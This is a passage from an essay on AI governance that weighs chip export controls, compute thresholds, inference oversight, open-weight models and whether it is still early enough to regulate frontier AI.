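American export controls are the clearest case so far of outsiders forcing laboratories to change something they would have preferred to keep. The controls led Chinese companies to use weaker Nvidia chips or try domestic ones. They worked partly because they targeted hardware, the least flexible part of the technology. Few companies can make an accelerator, and an accelerator is harder to copy than an algorithm. A ban on an algorithm such as DeepSeek's GRPO would be harder to enforce, because a government would have to monitor everyone who could implement it from the paper.

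Hardware limits can also still apply after methods change. Three of the proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* limit processing speed as well as training compute. Oversight begins at 16 Nvidia H100 chips in the strictest proposal and at 10¹⁸ operations per second, or about 1,000 such chips, in the loosest. These limits apply whether the chips are used to train a model or to answer questions.

A new method can change which chips matter. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* argued that American controls focused on training hardware and did not effectively limit China's access to chips suited to inference, such as Nvidia's H20. Inference can also run in many smaller data centres, whereas a large training run needs many closely connected chips. Ord therefore expects export controls, monitoring of data centres and checks on cloud customers to become less effective as inference grows. Ansari argues that cloud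 companies can much more easily identify a few large customers that train models than assess large numbers of small automated requests.

Chip controls are also crude. They can limit who gets computing power and how much, but they don't make a laboratory's training environments any safer. Only governments with authority over the suppliers can use them. The United States has that authority over Nvidia, but most countries do not. A government that has it could use chips, the rigid layer, to influence the flexible ones, for example by allowing large purchases only if a laboratory accepts independent inspections. The laboratory could then correct problems by changing its methods, without replacing its data centres. The government would still need inspectors who knew what to ask for.

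### Is it still early enough?

Some authors think AI is still in the early period of Collingridge's dilemma, when a technology is easy to change. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025) presents the EU's AI Act as early enough to prevent harm and flexible enough to allow innovation. One of its examples is the regulatory sandbox, in which developers test a system under an authority's supervision before selling it. Barkett and colleagues also think people can still interrupt the drift towards a disaster, but they are less confident about existing safety work, because a company can follow all its procedures while slowly accepting more risk.

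Others think part of the opportunity to steer AI has passed. Ansari cites an argument that capable open-weight models have made control through a few large computing companies partly obsolete. No law can recall every copy of R1, and anyone with the weights can train away safeguards inside the model. Ansari judges that commercial technology already exists for 15 of 20 ways to govern inference, but that none is adequate against a well-resourced state that runs a model itself. Barkett and colleagues point out that people learn to evaluate frontier systems mainly by building them, so each year of progress widens the gap in expertise between laboratories and outside inspectors. Companies planning hundreds of billions of dollars in capital spending also have strong reasons to resist rules that would leave their chips idle.

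History gives some evidence that late control can work. Eguiluz and colleagues note that an air passenger in the United States or Canada faced a 1 in 25,000 chance of a fatal crash per departure in 1959, compared with about 1 in 29 million in recent years in the United States or EU. Much of that improvement came after air travel was well established. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes a similar course for cars, with countries putting millions of dirty ones on the road and then cleaning them up. The article adds that catching up later works only if the harm in the meantime is neither sudden nor irreversible.

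The incidents of 2026 fit the dilemma poorly. They revealed a specific danger while laboratories could still change their training environments within days, so people had the knowledge and the technical means to act. They mostly lacked an authority that could order a laboratory to stop and check its repairs before it resumed. Governments can still create one, and it could act on the next model, which will arrive within months. Such an authority will not help with weights that laboratories have already released, and it becomes less useful if a single failure can do lasting damage.
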